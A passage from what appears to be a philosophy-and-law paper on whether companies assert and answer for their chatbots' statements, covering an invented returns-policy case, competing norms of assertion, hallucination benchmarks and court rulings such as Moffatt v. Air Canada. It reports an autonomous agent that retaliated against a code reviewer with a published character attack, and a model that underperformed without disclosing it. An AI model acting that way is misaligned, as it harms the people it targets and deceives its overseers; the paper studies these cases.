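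Saying the formula would also be reckless, because the owner expects some wrong answers and so cannot sincerely declare that all of them are true. He could sincerely promise instead, "Whatever return period it gives you, we will honour." The shop can keep this promise by accepting the headphones on day 45, even though the answer was a mistake. It could not make a wrong answer about battery life good in this way, so the promise works for the shop's own terms but not for facts beyond its control. It is also unclear when the shop made any such promise, since it only put a chatbot on a page.

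Neither formula would give the chatbot's answers better support. *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (2026) points out that accepting responsibility for a machine's claim does not provide grounds for it. When the chatbot replied, even a shop that promised to honour the 60 days would have had no evidence that its policy allowed them.

On Ludwig's account, silence after the conversation might bind the shop, but only if the shop clearly knew what the chatbot had said and had a chance to object. The shop knew nothing of this conversation until the customer came to the counter, and then it objected at once. In Lackey's example, a protester becomes a spokesperson because nobody objects. That silence gives her authority for later statements, but what she told reporters on the first day remains her own. Similarly, if the owner reads his chatbot's transcripts, finds wrong answers and leaves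 it running, his silence ties the shop more closely to later answers. If silence were the only thing that could bind a shop, owners could avoid being bound by never reading the transcripts.

### One chatbot and 200,000 customers

An invented example helps separate these proposals. Suppose the shop's chatbot answers the question about opened headphones in 200,000 conversations, each with a different customer. It says 30 days in 198,000 of them and 60 days in the other 2,000, or 1 per cent. Has the shop asserted a 30-day limit to some customers and a 60-day limit to others?

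| What binds the shop | The 198,000 customers told 30 days | The 2,000 customers told 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| Authority over the subject of returns | The shop asserted 30 days and is committed to it | The shop asserted 60 days and is committed to it |
| "Whatever it answers is true" | The shop is committed to 30 days without asserting it | The shop is committed to 60 days without asserting it |
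| "Whatever period it gives you, we will honour" | The shop must accept returns for 30 days | The shop must accept returns for 60 days |
| Silence | The written policy already commits the shop | The shop is not committed unless it learns of the answers and lets them stand |

A speaker can assert two contradictory things. A forgetful landlord does so if he tells one tenant that the rent is due on the first of the month and another that it is due on the fifth. The result is stranger if the shop tells everybody "Whatever it answers is true", because that commits the shop to a single policy that allows exactly 30 days and exactly 60. Promises to individual customers avoid the contradiction, since the shop can accept one customer's headphones on day 45 and refuse another's.

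Each customer sees only her own conversation, so she can't tell which answer the chatbot gave 99 per cent of the time. Someone with all the transcripts could, and the shop might say that this answer is its real statement and the rest is noise. Asking again could help the customer. If the errors were independent and all 200,000 customers asked twice, only about 20 would read "60" both times (200,000 × 0.01 × 0.01). But the errors may not be independent, because the same wording can produce the same mistake. A customer with a clear answer also has no reason to ask again, and she shouldn't have to do so to find out what the shop has told her.

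Nobody foresaw the answer "60", but the owner could have discovered that some customers would read it, though not which ones. A random sample of 100 transcripts would contain no such answer about 37 per cent of the time (0.99<sup>100</sup>), and a sample of 500 less than 1 per cent of the time (0.99<sup>500</sup>). If he could have found the problem in a day or two and never looked, he was careless, which is relevant to whether the shop is liable. But his carelessness isn't evidence that the shop asserted anything, because a shopkeeper can be just as careless about a loose roof tile, and that involves no assertion.

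If 100 human clerks replaced the chatbot, served 2,000 customers each and together gave the same number of wrong answers, their manager would not have foreseen those answers either. Yet on Lackey's account of careless spokespersons, the shop would have told 2,000 people that they have 60 days. So if the shop is not committed to the chatbot's answers, the reason cannot simply be that nobody foresaw them. It would also be odd if the shop could escape its commitments to 2,000 customers by replacing the clerks with software that makes mistakes just as often.

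Unlike the chatbot, a clerk who says "60" usually believes it and intends the customer to believe it, so a Gricean can find a communicative intention. According to *AI Agents and the Law*, a human agent who exceeds her authority is also liable for what she did beyond it. Nobody can collect money from a chatbot, so the shop's commitment matters more because the customer has no one else to turn to. The chatbot's lack of intention is a reason to doubt that the shop asserted the 60 days, but a poor reason to release the shop from having to defend the answer or take it back.

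### Vouching for a machine and vouching for an answer

The shop could vouch for its chatbot in general without vouching for the 60-day answer. Goldberg's thermometer objection supports this, since a manufacturer can vouch for a thermometer in general but not for the reading a father gets when he takes his daughter's temperature. Similarly, the shop could vouch that its chatbot is right 99 times in 100. In the invented example, that claim would be true despite the 2,000 wrong answers. It would give each customer good evidence for her answer, but not the shop's word that the answer is correct.

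Freiman and Miller reply that the paperboy brings Constable Azoulay his wife Betty's message without vouching for it. This may even help the shop. If somebody along the way had garbled the message, and the paperboy had reported that Betty was ill, she would not have told her husband that she was ill. A chatbot that has the 30-day policy among its documents and produces "60" looks rather like a garbled relay. The shop could say that it sent the right message and something went wrong on the way.

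A better answer to the thermometer objection is that the manufacturer has no control over the child's temperature and never invited the father to ask whether she was ill, whereas the shop invited questions about its own terms. The shop also chose the messenger, while in the other story it was the constable who stopped the paperboy. Someone who picks an unreliable messenger to announce her own decisions, and can check the announcements better than anyone else, can't reasonably expect the recipients to bear the consequences of the messenger's mistakes.

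Sparrow and Flenady argue that somebody must vouch for a machine. They rely on the philosopher Robert Brandom's view that asserting something means taking responsibility for it, which includes being ready to give reasons for it. If machines cannot be responsible for what they do, they cannot assert anything. Sparrow and Flenady call the result the testimony gap. Unless a human being vouches for the machine, they say, its outputs are "evidentially worthless". They compare the outputs to those of Brandom's parrot, which reliably squawks "That is red" when it sees something red. A listener can infer that something red is nearby, as she might from a photocell, but she is then responsible for the inference.

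Given the parrot example, "worthless" seems too strong. A customer who knew that the chatbot was right 99 times in 100 would have good evidence about the time limit even if nobody had vouched for the answer. But if the chatbot was wrong in her case, she would have nobody to hold to that answer. So the testimony gap seems to be mainly a lack of commitment, and only sometimes a lack of evidence.

Their worry about holding people to claims they could not stand behind hardly applies to the shop, which can check any answer about returns against its own policy. Holding the shop to those answers is therefore much fairer than holding a developer to everything its model produces about medieval history. Sparrow and Flenady think that communities work out over time who may vouch for which machines, much as judges develop the common law, and that these decisions may always need revising. They therefore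 describe the gap as something people can plaster over but never fill.

### Whether companies answer for particular errors

Löhr thinks that speaking machines leave a responsibility gap that companies cannot close. A responsibility gap is a case that calls for someone to answer for an outcome, although it would be unfair to make anyone do so. Löhr borrows an example from Matthias's 2004 discussion of such gaps. An elevator that learns from the traffic in an office building leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could neither predict nor control this, because the elevator had adjusted its own settings after it was sold.

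Critics reply that such cases may simply be accidents, in which nobody need be responsible. Löhr thinks this reply fails for speech, because speech creates obligations to particular people. A drunk driver has to answer to the whole community, whereas someone who tells a friend that the bank is open on Sundays owes it to that friend to be right. Löhr calls such obligations directed. His case against the proxy view is roughly this:

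1. An assertion or promise makes someone answerable to the person who receives it.
2. A company cannot control or foresee the particular outputs of a chatbot that keeps learning after the sale.
3. So the company answers for the product and its defects, but not for particular errors.
4. The chatbot cannot answer for them either, on our ordinary notion of responsibility.
5. So nobody is answerable to the person who received the false statement or broken promise.

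In one of his examples, Alexa tells its owner that a film starts at 8 pm, but that is the Hong Kong time and she is back in Amsterdam. Alexa apologises and promises to be more careful. Löhr would treat this error like the false report of sunshine, for which Amazon is responsible only if such mistakes continue for months and the device proves defective. He also expects Amazon to take responsibility if Alexa makes racist remarks.

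The step from 2 to 3 is doubtful. Löhr says that if you tell a friend the sun is shining and it isn't, you owe your friend an apology or an excuse. A speaker may offer the excuse "I couldn't have known", but that doesn't show that she owed nothing to the person she misinformed. Löhr also thinks Amazon owes an apology to a buyer who gets socks instead of chocolate, though Amazon presumably did not foresee that mix-up. So companies do answer for some particular errors they did not foresee. Amazon answers for the wrong delivery because it sells chocolate, but not for a false statement that the sun is shining, because it doesn't supply the weather.

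In a harder example, Alexa promises to buy a new Amazon product as soon as it becomes available, then fails to do so. Löhr argues that Amazon cannot give the owner a reason, because it can check whether the program works but cannot see why it failed to place this order. But a shop that loses a parcel may never find out how, and it still owes the customer an apology and another parcel. A better defence for Amazon is that Alexa was shopping as the owner's proxy, in which case an order that never reached Amazon did not commit Amazon to anything. But Amazon built Alexa to take such orders, and the owner could fairly say that she placed hers when she spoke to it.

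Even if Löhr is right about Alexa, his conclusion does not extend to the headphones shop. The shop runs its chatbot itself and uses it to answer the customer, rather than selling it to her. If a trainee clerk had told her 60 days, the shop could not reply that nobody owed her an explanation because the clerk was still learning.

Perhaps nobody owes Alexa's owner an answer about the film or the sunshine. Löhr thinks that unless we broaden our notion of responsibility, we must accept that chatbots do not speak, which would leave us with no language for what they do. But "quasi-assertion" and "make-believe" are attempts to provide that language. A false statement also probably does not always leave someone owed an apology. A traveller who reads the wrong time from an abandoned station clock is misled, but she has no reason to expect an apology.

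### Off-topic, provoked and hostile outputs

Blanket authorization works best for errors on the chatbot's own subject, such as the 60 days, and less well when the chatbot strays from that subject. Suppose the customer mentions that the headphones give her a headache, and the chatbot recommends a dangerously high dose of painkillers. The shop did not set it up to give medical advice, just as Philip Morris did not appoint its spokesperson to discuss films. The shop has therefore asserted nothing about the dose, but it might still be liable for the harm, because it offered the public a system that could give such advice. The boundary of the subject is also vague. A claim that the headphones run for 40 hours on one charge isn't about returns, yet a customer could reasonably expect a headphone shop to stand by it.

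Users can also provoke an output. If the customer types "Repeat after me: you can return them within ten years" and the chatbot obeys, the sentence is about returns, but the shop has not told her she has ten years, because she supplied the words and knows they do not answer any question. If she shows the reply to a friend without her prompt, the shop has not told him either, although he may think it has. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* argues that a chatbot cannot speak in the eyes of the law, so either the user or the company must be responsible when its words cause harm. It notes that Eugene Volokh, writing about libel by chatbots, also considers only those two parties. If a user dictates a sentence and then shows it to others, she is the obvious one to hold responsible.

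The choice is less clear if she only insists. Suppose she types three times that her neighbour got 60 days, and the chatbot then agrees that she can have 60 too. Her insistence helped to cause the answer, but a clerk who gives in to a persistent customer can still commit the shop. Every reply depends partly on a prompt, so a user can't be responsible for a reply merely because her prompt helped to cause it.

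An agent that works by itself on the open internet raises a different problem, because its readers may not know who it is working for. HIIG's *The bot that bit back* (2026), a blog post from a Berlin institute for internet research, describes how, in February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted code to matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a platform where users give an AI program a personality and goals and let it work with little oversight. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who reviews submissions to the library, rejected the code under a new rule that every contribution must have a human contact who can take responsibility for it. The agent then collected public information about Shambaugh and published a post that portrayed him as an insecure person protecting his influence.

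Unless the agent's owner asked for the post about Shambaugh or publicly stood by it afterwards, they did not assert its claims and are not committed to them. Suppose the owner had told the agent only to contribute to software projects. An attack on a reviewer's character would hardly fall within that authorization. A defender of blanket authorization could say that it covered anything that might help get the code accepted, but that would be giving the agent a goal, not a subject to speak on. A man who asks a friend to get him a table at a full restaurant has not asserted whatever story the friend tells the head waiter. The post also appeared under the agent's name, so readers could not take it as the word of any particular person, whereas the headphones customer could see the shop's name on the page.

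They may still be liable for the damage. HIIG distinguishes responsibility for a particular statement from responsibility for creating or operating a system that can produce harmful ones, and suggests that the second may fit better where no human decided what the agent would say. Those responsible could include the people who trained the model, those who deployed the agent and those who designed the environment in which it published the post. HIIG adds that the more autonomous a system is, the harder it is to trace an output to any of them.

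Löhr's directed obligations do not capture Shambaugh's complaint, because a speaker owes them to the audience. The post may have misled its readers, but Shambaugh was its subject, and his reputation suffered. He needed someone who could take the post down and answer for the damage, whether or not that person had asserted anything. The rule he had applied to the agent's code likewise required a human who would answer for what the agent submitted.

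## Which norms machine statements answer to

Anyone who has to answer for a machine's statement needs to know what was wrong with it. The 60-day sentence is little help here, because it breaks every rule that anyone is likely to propose. It was false, so nobody could have known it, the chatbot had no good grounds for it, and it contradicted the shop's own policy. To tell the rules apart, we need statements that break some of them and keep others. Suppose that the chatbot produces these three:

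- The shop forgets to attach its returns policy. The chatbot replies "You have 30 days" because many shops allow 30, and this happens to be right.
- A customer asks for a summary of the manufacturer's leaflet and reads "The battery lasts 40 hours." The leaflet does give that figure, but it is a misprint for 24.
- With the policy attached, the chatbot correctly replies "You have 30 days, under section 7 of our returns policy." The policy has only four sections.

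| Rule | Lucky "30 days" | "40 hours", from the leaflet | "30 days", citing section 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Keeps it | Breaks it | The time limit keeps it, the citation breaks it |
| Knowledge | Breaks it | Breaks it | The time limit may keep it, the citation breaks it |
| Justification | Breaks it | Keeps it, if the leaflet seems trustworthy | The time limit may keep it, the citation breaks it |
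| Fidelity to a source | Has no source | Keeps it | The time limit keeps it, the citation breaks it |

A norm that requires only truth is too lenient because it permits lucky guesses. The chatbot might have given the same reply to a customer of a shop that allows 14 days, and a customer of either shop could fairly have asked the shop, "How do you know?" If nearly all shops allowed 30 days, the chatbot would have had some evidence for that figure, but it should then have presented it as an inference from what other shops do.

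Fidelity and truth conflict less than they seem to. "According to the leaflet, the battery lasts 40 hours" is both faithful and true, because it is about the leaflet. The chatbot left out "according to the leaflet", and whether that matters depends on what the user asked. Someone who asked for a summary will probably understand that the figure comes from the leaflet, but someone who asked how long the battery lasts will take it as a claim about the battery. Freiman and Miller can allow for this, since they tie the norm for a quasi-assertion to the norm for human testimony in the same context. The paperboy in their example was responsible only for passing the message on accurately.

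The invented section 7 shows that a single reply can contain several statements. A test that checked only the time limit would pass this reply, although the customer might ask the assistant at the counter to look up a section that doesn't exist. The citation also misleads her about how well supported the answer is, which she cannot judge from the answer alone.

### Rules for something that may have no beliefs

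A rule to assert only what one believes is hard to apply to a chatbot until we know whether chatbots believe anything. Williamson's knowledge norm has the same problem if knowledge requires belief, as most philosophers think. Bernard Williams, however, was willing to say that a machine without beliefs could know when a plane leaves.

In her work on individual speakers, Jennifer Lackey argues that a speaker can properly assert something she does not believe. One of her examples is a creationist teacher who teaches evolution properly without believing it. On Lackey's norm, as Zheng and colleagues state it, a speaker should assert something only if it is reasonable for her to believe it and she asserts it at least partly for that reason. The teacher meets this condition because she has good evidence for evolution and bases her lesson on that evidence. Billy Wheeler asks why, if testifiers need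 not believe what they say, instruments cannot testify too.

Lackey's norm still mentions a person for whom a belief would be reasonable, but one can adapt it. The adapted norm requires that the information available to the system make the output reasonable for a person to believe, and that the output depend on that information. A chatbot with the policy attached might fail the second condition by producing "30" without using the policy. The shop can test for this, without deciding whether the chatbot has beliefs, by changing 30 to 21 in a copy of the policy and seeing whether the reply changes.

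This adapted norm seems the best candidate for quasi-assertions that answer ordinary questions, and fidelity seems the best one when the user asks for a summary. The adapted norm permits some false answers. If a customer had asked directly about battery life and the leaflet was the best evidence available, "40 hours" would have been a reasonable answer. The shop should still correct it once somebody notices the misprint, because the customer wanted the truth.

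### Outputs, designs and deployments

The rules discussed so far apply to sentences. Others apply to how a developer builds a system or how a shop uses it, and breaking one kind of rule doesn't necessarily mean breaking the others. Freiman and Miller note that car manufacturers design speedometers to show more than the car's actual speed, for reasons of safety and liability. The reading is false, but the manufacturer may still have acted responsibly. Conversely, a shop that never tests its chatbot has been careless even if every reply so far has been true.

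Wheeler uses an example to argue that the norms for people who testify are separate from the norms for people who believe them. Jim steals a diamond and Jill buys it from him, asking no questions. Both do wrong, but only Jim is guilty of theft, and if he had fooled Jill into thinking the diamond was legitimately for sale, she would have done nothing wrong. Likewise, a baseless sentence does not by itself show that the people behind it did wrong, because that depends on what they did.

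Norms for designers can be specific. Boaz Miller and Isaac Record drew up requirements for search engines that autocomplete queries, treating the suggestions as a form of testimony. They concluded that no fully automated system could meet these requirements, so human judgement had to play a part. Checking suggestions one at a time could not have shown this.

What designers owe to users also affects what users can reasonably believe. Goldberg used to hold that a person relying on a thermometer had only her own grounds, such as its track record or her trust in the manufacturer. Goldberg (2017), in *Epistemically engineered environments*, argues that she can also draw on the social practices in which people design, make and use instruments. The norms of these practices require instruments to be reliable and easy to interpret. Someone familiar with the practices can infer that the makers have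 probably followed the norms, and is entitled to expect that they have. She can therefore depend on people she has never met, through an instrument that cannot tell her things as they could.

This changes the verdict on some familiar cases. A man looks at a stopped clock when it happens to show the right time. Philosophers usually say his belief about the time is justified but too lucky to be knowledge. Goldberg's view is that this is correct only if nobody was supposed to check the clock. If there is a practice of checking clocks for stoppages, the man was entitled to expect that somebody had checked this one. Because nobody had, his belief may not be justified.

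By the same reasoning, if shops are supposed to check their chatbots against their policies, the headphones customer's belief in the 60 days may have lacked justification because the shop had not done its part. This is a judgment about her belief, and it helps her complaint because the failure was the shop's. It is unclear, however, whether checking chatbots is an established practice. People have maintained public clocks for centuries, whereas shops have had chatbots like this one for a few years, and many customers have heard that chatbots make things up. Her expectation that the shop had checked is still fairly strong, because the chatbot was describing the shop's own terms. Goldberg adds that when an innovation affects how people use an instrument, they are entitled to expect that someone will have informed them. A shop that replaces a searchable policy with software that can invent a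 returns period has made such an innovation.

### Insincerity by design

A baseless answer is a different fault from a dishonest one. Nickel describes a navigation system that sent drivers past a coffee chain's cafés because the chain had paid the system's engineers. The system worked exactly as the engineers intended. On his account, a machine's speech is insincere if its function is to report the truth and a designer who knows this deliberately makes it fall short for some other purpose. He is also willing to call a truthful machine's speech sincere, in a relevant sense, if the engineer never considered making it untruthful.

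The call-centre message "your call is third in line" fits this account when the designers chose the number to stop callers hanging up. The speedometer is a borderline case. It is designed to overstate the speed, but it performs its function well if that function is to keep drivers within the limit.

Wheeler (2020), in *Reliabilism and the Testimony of Robots*, argues that at least some robots can testify. He requires that such robots be able to deceive, partly because of his view of trust. Freiman and Miller report a second reason, which is that members of a community of inquirers sometimes need to keep things to themselves, for example when scientists are racing to publish first. Wheeler also discusses experiments in which people played games with robots and treated the deceptive ones as human players.

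Those experiments are evidence about how people react to deception, but they don't show that trust requires the possibility of being deceived. A customer who suspects the shop's chatbot of understating the returns period probably suspects the shop, which could have instructed the chatbot to do so. So even if trust does require someone who could deceive her, the shop can meet that requirement.

Cases where nobody plans the deception are harder to classify. Suppose the call centre's designers never choose a number. They install software that tries out different numbers and keeps whichever makes callers wait longest, and it settles on "third" for everyone. Bernard Williams's contrast between insincerity and mechanical failure doesn't cover this case, because nobody decided to mislead the callers and the software hasn't broken down. On Nickel's definition, the message is not insincere, at least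 until the designers find out and leave it running. Such cases need not be imaginary. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some tasks without saying so.

Owain Evans and colleagues had already proposed a broader idea in *Truthful AI* (2021), where they counted falsehoods as AI "lies" if a person or a training process actively selects for them. This seems the better way to classify the queue software, whose false messages, unlike accidental errors, persist because they mislead callers. The classification does not require that the software intend anything or that its designers be liars. The designers may instead have been negligent, if they rewarded the software for keeping callers on the line and never checked what it told them.

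### Grounds that others can inspect

Evans and colleagues also proposed a standard against negligent falsehoods, which are false statements that an AI system should have been able to recognise as too likely to be false. They expected such standards to rise as systems improved. This standard suits a machine whose beliefs are in dispute, because an evaluator can assess what the system could detect without deciding what it believed.

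*No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* proposes a stricter rule for a narrower range of statements. The rule applies to high-stakes matters, such as those affecting public debate or someone's health, liberty or legal status. A machine may answer yes or no on these matters only if it can produce a certificate, a record of its grounds that an auditor can check and the public can challenge. Otherwise it must answer "Undetermined".

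The idea behind the certificate rule comes from the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who held that one may assert that something exists only if one can construct an example. Williamson's knowledge norm is more permissive, because a person might know from indirect evidence that an official took a bribe without knowing the details. Under the certificate rule, a machine would have to identify the official, the favour and the payment before making the same claim.

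The paper illustrates this with a fictional cabinet secretary who awards oil leases. Its chatbot may call him seriously corrupt only if, among other things, he received a benefit worth at least $500,000 and an official finding links it to the leases. At first, incomplete records show only that he received between $300,000 and $800,000, and there is no official finding, so the chatbot must answer "Undetermined". A congressional committee then obtains documents that narrow the range to between $760,000 and $840,000. It also finds that the payments bought favourable terms, so the chatbot may now make the accusation. A citizen who accepts the committee's findings and the chatbot's answer can still ask who set the threshold at $500,000.

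One proven exchange is enough to support the accusation, but denying it requires grounds that rule out every way the secretary could have met the definition. Failing to find an exchange is not enough. The paper argues more generally that a system promising a certified yes or no in every case would need a method that settles every case. Where no such method is available, designers can let the system give uncertified verdicts, treat a lack of proof as disproof, exclude the difficult cases, or let it answer "Undetermined". The paper recommends the last option.

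A lucky guess would fail this rule because it has no grounds, and an invented section 7 would fail as soon as an auditor looked for it. The misprinted leaflet might pass. The paper acknowledges that a finding from a committee controlled by the people it was investigating might pass too. The rule therefore requires justification that other people can see, but it doesn't guarantee truth.

It also has drawbacks. Someone must first work out exactly which claims a passage of free-flowing text makes, and the paper doesn't solve that problem. The label "undetermined" can also do harm if it stays beside a person's name for months, because readers may take it as a sign of guilt. Finally, few readers may inspect the certificates, in which case much would depend on the auditors. The paper cites an experiment on political searches in which cues such as cited sources did not make people significantly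 more likely to choose to verify an answer.

All this would be excessive for a question about headphones. But the shop could easily display the relevant line of its policy beside each reply, and then the customer might have seen the 30 herself.

### What measurements can show

Zheng and colleagues' experiments with Moore's paradox also tested which norm fits the speakers that language models simulate. One candidate was "Assert only what you believe", and another was to assert only what one has proper justification for. The two differ over someone like Robin, who has good engineering evidence that a glass skywalk is safe but cannot bring herself to believe it. The belief norm permits her to say that the skywalk isn't safe, while the justification norm permits her to say that it is.

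For 12 such situations, each model rated from 0 to 10 how likely Robin was to say each of four sentences. The researchers then compared the ratings with what a speaker following each norm could say. Ratings from the Qwen, Gemma and Claude Haiku models fitted the belief norm best, whether or not the models reasoned before answering. When they reasoned first, the K2 models gave ratings that fitted both norms equally well.

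These models rated what Robin was likely to say, which is not enough to conclude that they accept a belief norm. Even a firm defender of the justification norm would predict that a frightened person will call the skywalk unsafe. A model could also predict that people will say what they believe and still answer customers only from the documents it has been given.

Tests of guessing bear more directly on how the models themselves behave. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a benchmark from an independent testing firm, asks factual questions about subjects such as law, health and software. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model fails to answer correctly, including those it answers partially or not at all. In autumn 2026 the lowest rates were 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial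 Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at maximum effort, had a rate of 51 per cent, down from 92 per cent for its predecessor.

A high rate doesn't mean that a model is usually wrong, because the rate excludes the questions it answers correctly. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68 per cent of the questions correctly, more than any other model, but its overall score was 46, against 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon. If the overall score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as the firm's description suggests, Fable 5.1 got about 22 per cent wrong. Carbon's figures imply that it got about 59 per cent right and 5 per cent wrong. A user would choose Carbon over Fable 5.1 if avoiding false answers mattered more than getting as many true ones as possible.

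The scoring has a fairly lenient norm built into it. If a right answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point and silence scores zero, then a model that has a probability *p* of being right gains 2*p* − 1 points on average by answering, so it does better to answer whenever *p* is above one half. This standard falls far short of requiring knowledge, and a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. A model that answered correctly but invented a source might also get full marks, unless the grader checked the source.

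The figures are more useful as evidence about design. Some models guess on 4 or 11 per cent of the questions they cannot answer, which makes it harder for other developers to maintain that frequent guessing is unavoidable. This affects what Evans and colleagues would call negligent, and perhaps what Goldberg would let users expect. A low rate can have a drawback, though, because a model can achieve one by refusing to answer most of the questions that are difficult for it.

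### Following a norm and answering to it

A model that never guessed would conform perfectly to a norm against guessing, but that would not make it answerable to the norm. A departures board can be right every day for a year without being answerable to anyone. A sales assistant who usually lies to customers is still answerable for breaking the norm against lying.

Leighton regards this as a difference in kind, so getting better at the first does not gradually lead to the second. Suppose a user tells a model that the capital of Australia is Canberra, not Sydney. The model apologises and gives the right answer for the rest of the conversation, but in a new one it may produce "Sydney" again. Leighton takes this to show that no genuine revision occurred. It may only show that the model has no memory of the exchange. A forgetful clerk could make the same mistake tomorrow, and people would still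 hold him to what he said today. Leighton answers that memory is irrelevant, because a model could retrieve its earlier statement and still not treat it as a commitment that limits what it may say next.

Leighton thinks that a model's developers, deployers and users are responsible for its outputs. Sparrow and Flenady describe the idea that a human is always responsible for what machines decide as "an article of faith" in AI ethics. Separating the norms for outputs from the norms for people gives some reason to doubt that idea. The manufacturer is responsible for the misprinted battery life, and the shop is responsible for an untested returns chatbot. But a developer may have done everything it reasonably could to stop its model inventing citations, and the shop may have tested the chatbot carefully. If the chatbot still invents a section 7, its reply breaks a norm that nobody involved has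 broken.

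## How courts attribute chatbot statements

In 2013, Nickel imagined an airline that might disown its automated ticket sales. Courts have since heard similar arguments from companies, including Air Canada.

### Air Canada's bereavement fares

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022. While looking for a flight from Vancouver, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that people who had "already travelled" could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that stated the opposite. Moffatt bought two tickets, applied within a week and spent the winter asking for the money. An Air Canada employee conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out the link.

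In the small-claims decision *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal treated a claim over the airline's chatbot as one of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its representation was untrue or misleading, that it made the representation negligently, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result.

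Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions and called the argument "remarkable". It held that the chatbot was "just a part of Air Canada's website" and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. It also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers did not have to check one part of the website against another.

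The tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt had paid for the flights and the reduced fare. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02. Air Canada would have paid the same $650.88 if it had honored the discount as the chatbot described it, although the tribunal based its decision on carelessness rather than on a promise.

The tribunal treated the chatbot's reply both as the airline's own representation and as information that the airline had to check. It said little about why the representation was the airline's, beyond comparing the chatbot to an ordinary web page, which someone at a company normally writes or approves. Air Canada also never explained how its chatbot worked. The decision doesn't rule out that an employee wrote the misleading sentence in advance, so *Moffatt* is weaker evidence about how courts treat unforeseen outputs than it first appears.

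### Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick

A German case deals with unforeseen outputs more directly. Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company, had a chatbot that answered questions and booked appointments. In April 2025 someone asked it whether the company's two managing directors, doctors known publicly as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. It replied that they were, and offered an appointment. When asked again, it called them specialists in "aesthetic medicine" and then in "aesthetic treatments", neither of which is a specialist title in Germany. Neither man had completed specialist training, and the company's website had never claimed they had.

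After a consumer association, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, complained, Aesthetify switched the chatbot off. It then instructed the chatbot to answer neutrally about specialist titles and added a filter that blocked the German word for a medical specialist. But Aesthetify refused to sign an undertaking to pay a penalty for any repetition, and the association sued.

Aesthetify argued that the chatbot's answers were not the company's own acts, because the chatbot worked autonomously from statistical probabilities and no human decided on any particular answer. It also argued that nobody could have foreseen the false titles, because a contractor had trained the chatbot only on the company's texts, which contained no such errors. Finally, it relied on rules under which businesses such as online marketplaces are responsible for what third parties do only if they have failed in a duty to check or prevent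 it.

The Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected this defence on 12 May 2026, in case I-4 UKl 3/25. It held that a company's conduct includes what it does by technical means. Aesthetify had chosen to run the chatbot and could limit its answers, as the quick repair showed. The chatbot was therefore the company's means of communicating with patients, not a third party. The court compared it to software that generates contracts, which Germany's Federal Court of Justice had considered in 2021. The Hamm court acknowledged that the contract software assembled passages written by people and that the chatbot perhaps did not, but it considered this difference irrelevant because both programs produced each result without a human decision.

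This reasoning is close to the argument from blanket authorization, since a general decision to use the chatbot makes the company answerable for sentences that nobody approved. The court treated the answers as the company's own commercial acts. However, conduct in law also includes omissions and acts that involve no statement, so a company's own act need not be its assertion.

The court added that Aesthetify would have lost even under the rules about third parties. It was obvious that patients were likely to ask about the doctors' qualifications and that the chatbot might invent an answer, and the company could easily have prevented this before launch. On this alternative ground, the answers were information that the company had to check, so the court could have made the same order without deciding that they were the company's own acts. The court left open what would happen if a user had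 provoked a false answer with a slanted question.

The order forbids Aesthetify to repeat the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 if it does, and requires it to pay the association €260 in costs. The court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, and according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the judgment was not yet final in June.

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that the Canadian and German decisions may belong to a trend in which courts effectively hold companies strictly liable for their chatbots' statements, even when the companies were not careless. That fits the Hamm court's main ground better than it fits *Moffatt*, where the tribunal found the airline careless.

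### Google's AI Overviews

The clearest ruling on whose statement an output is concerns the summaries Google shows above its search results. In LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich considered a case in which someone typed the name of a publisher's online shop and accepted Google's suggestion to add the German word for "scam". The summary began with "Yes", described dishonest practices such as luring customers into subscriptions, and gave advice on what to do. It had confused two related publishing companies with other businesses, a connection that none of the pages it linked to made.

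Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information and that the links made this clear. The court disagreed because the summary reworded and restructured the search results and, above all, contained claims that no source had made. The court held that these were Google's own statements, since Google had introduced the AI and only Google could influence its algorithms.

So the fact that the software had invented something counted in favour of attributing the statement to the company. This fits Nickel's distinction between a mere medium and a machine that produces original content. The court also held that a statement's meaning depends on how a reasonable audience would understand it, not on what the speaker intended, which makes Grice's requirement largely irrelevant. It was not persuaded by the argument that readers could check the links, since people are normally not released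 from liability for a statement just because others can disprove it. It added that the summaries would be much less useful if readers had to check every one.

The ruling goes further than the headphones case, because Google has no more authority over a publisher's billing practices than a general-purpose assistant has over a shop's returns policy. Perhaps the difference is that Google places the summary at the top of its own page as the answer to a search. The court also feared that the publishers would lack adequate protection if Google were not liable, because they could not sue the owners of the linked websites over claims those websites had never made. That is a good reason to hold Google liable, but it does not depend on whether Google or anyone else made a statement.

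The injunction is only preliminary, and MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026) reported in June that Google was contesting it.

### Defamation without a human author

American defamation cases have mostly depended on questions other than attribution. A plaintiff must usually show publication, meaning that a false and damaging statement reached someone other than its subject. The plaintiff must also show fault, which for a private person is often negligence. A public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

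A court can find that a company published a statement with no human author if the company's system delivered the text to a reader. Fault is harder to establish because no person had any beliefs about the sentence when the software produced it. A court can look instead at how people designed and tested the system, or at what they did after somebody complained.

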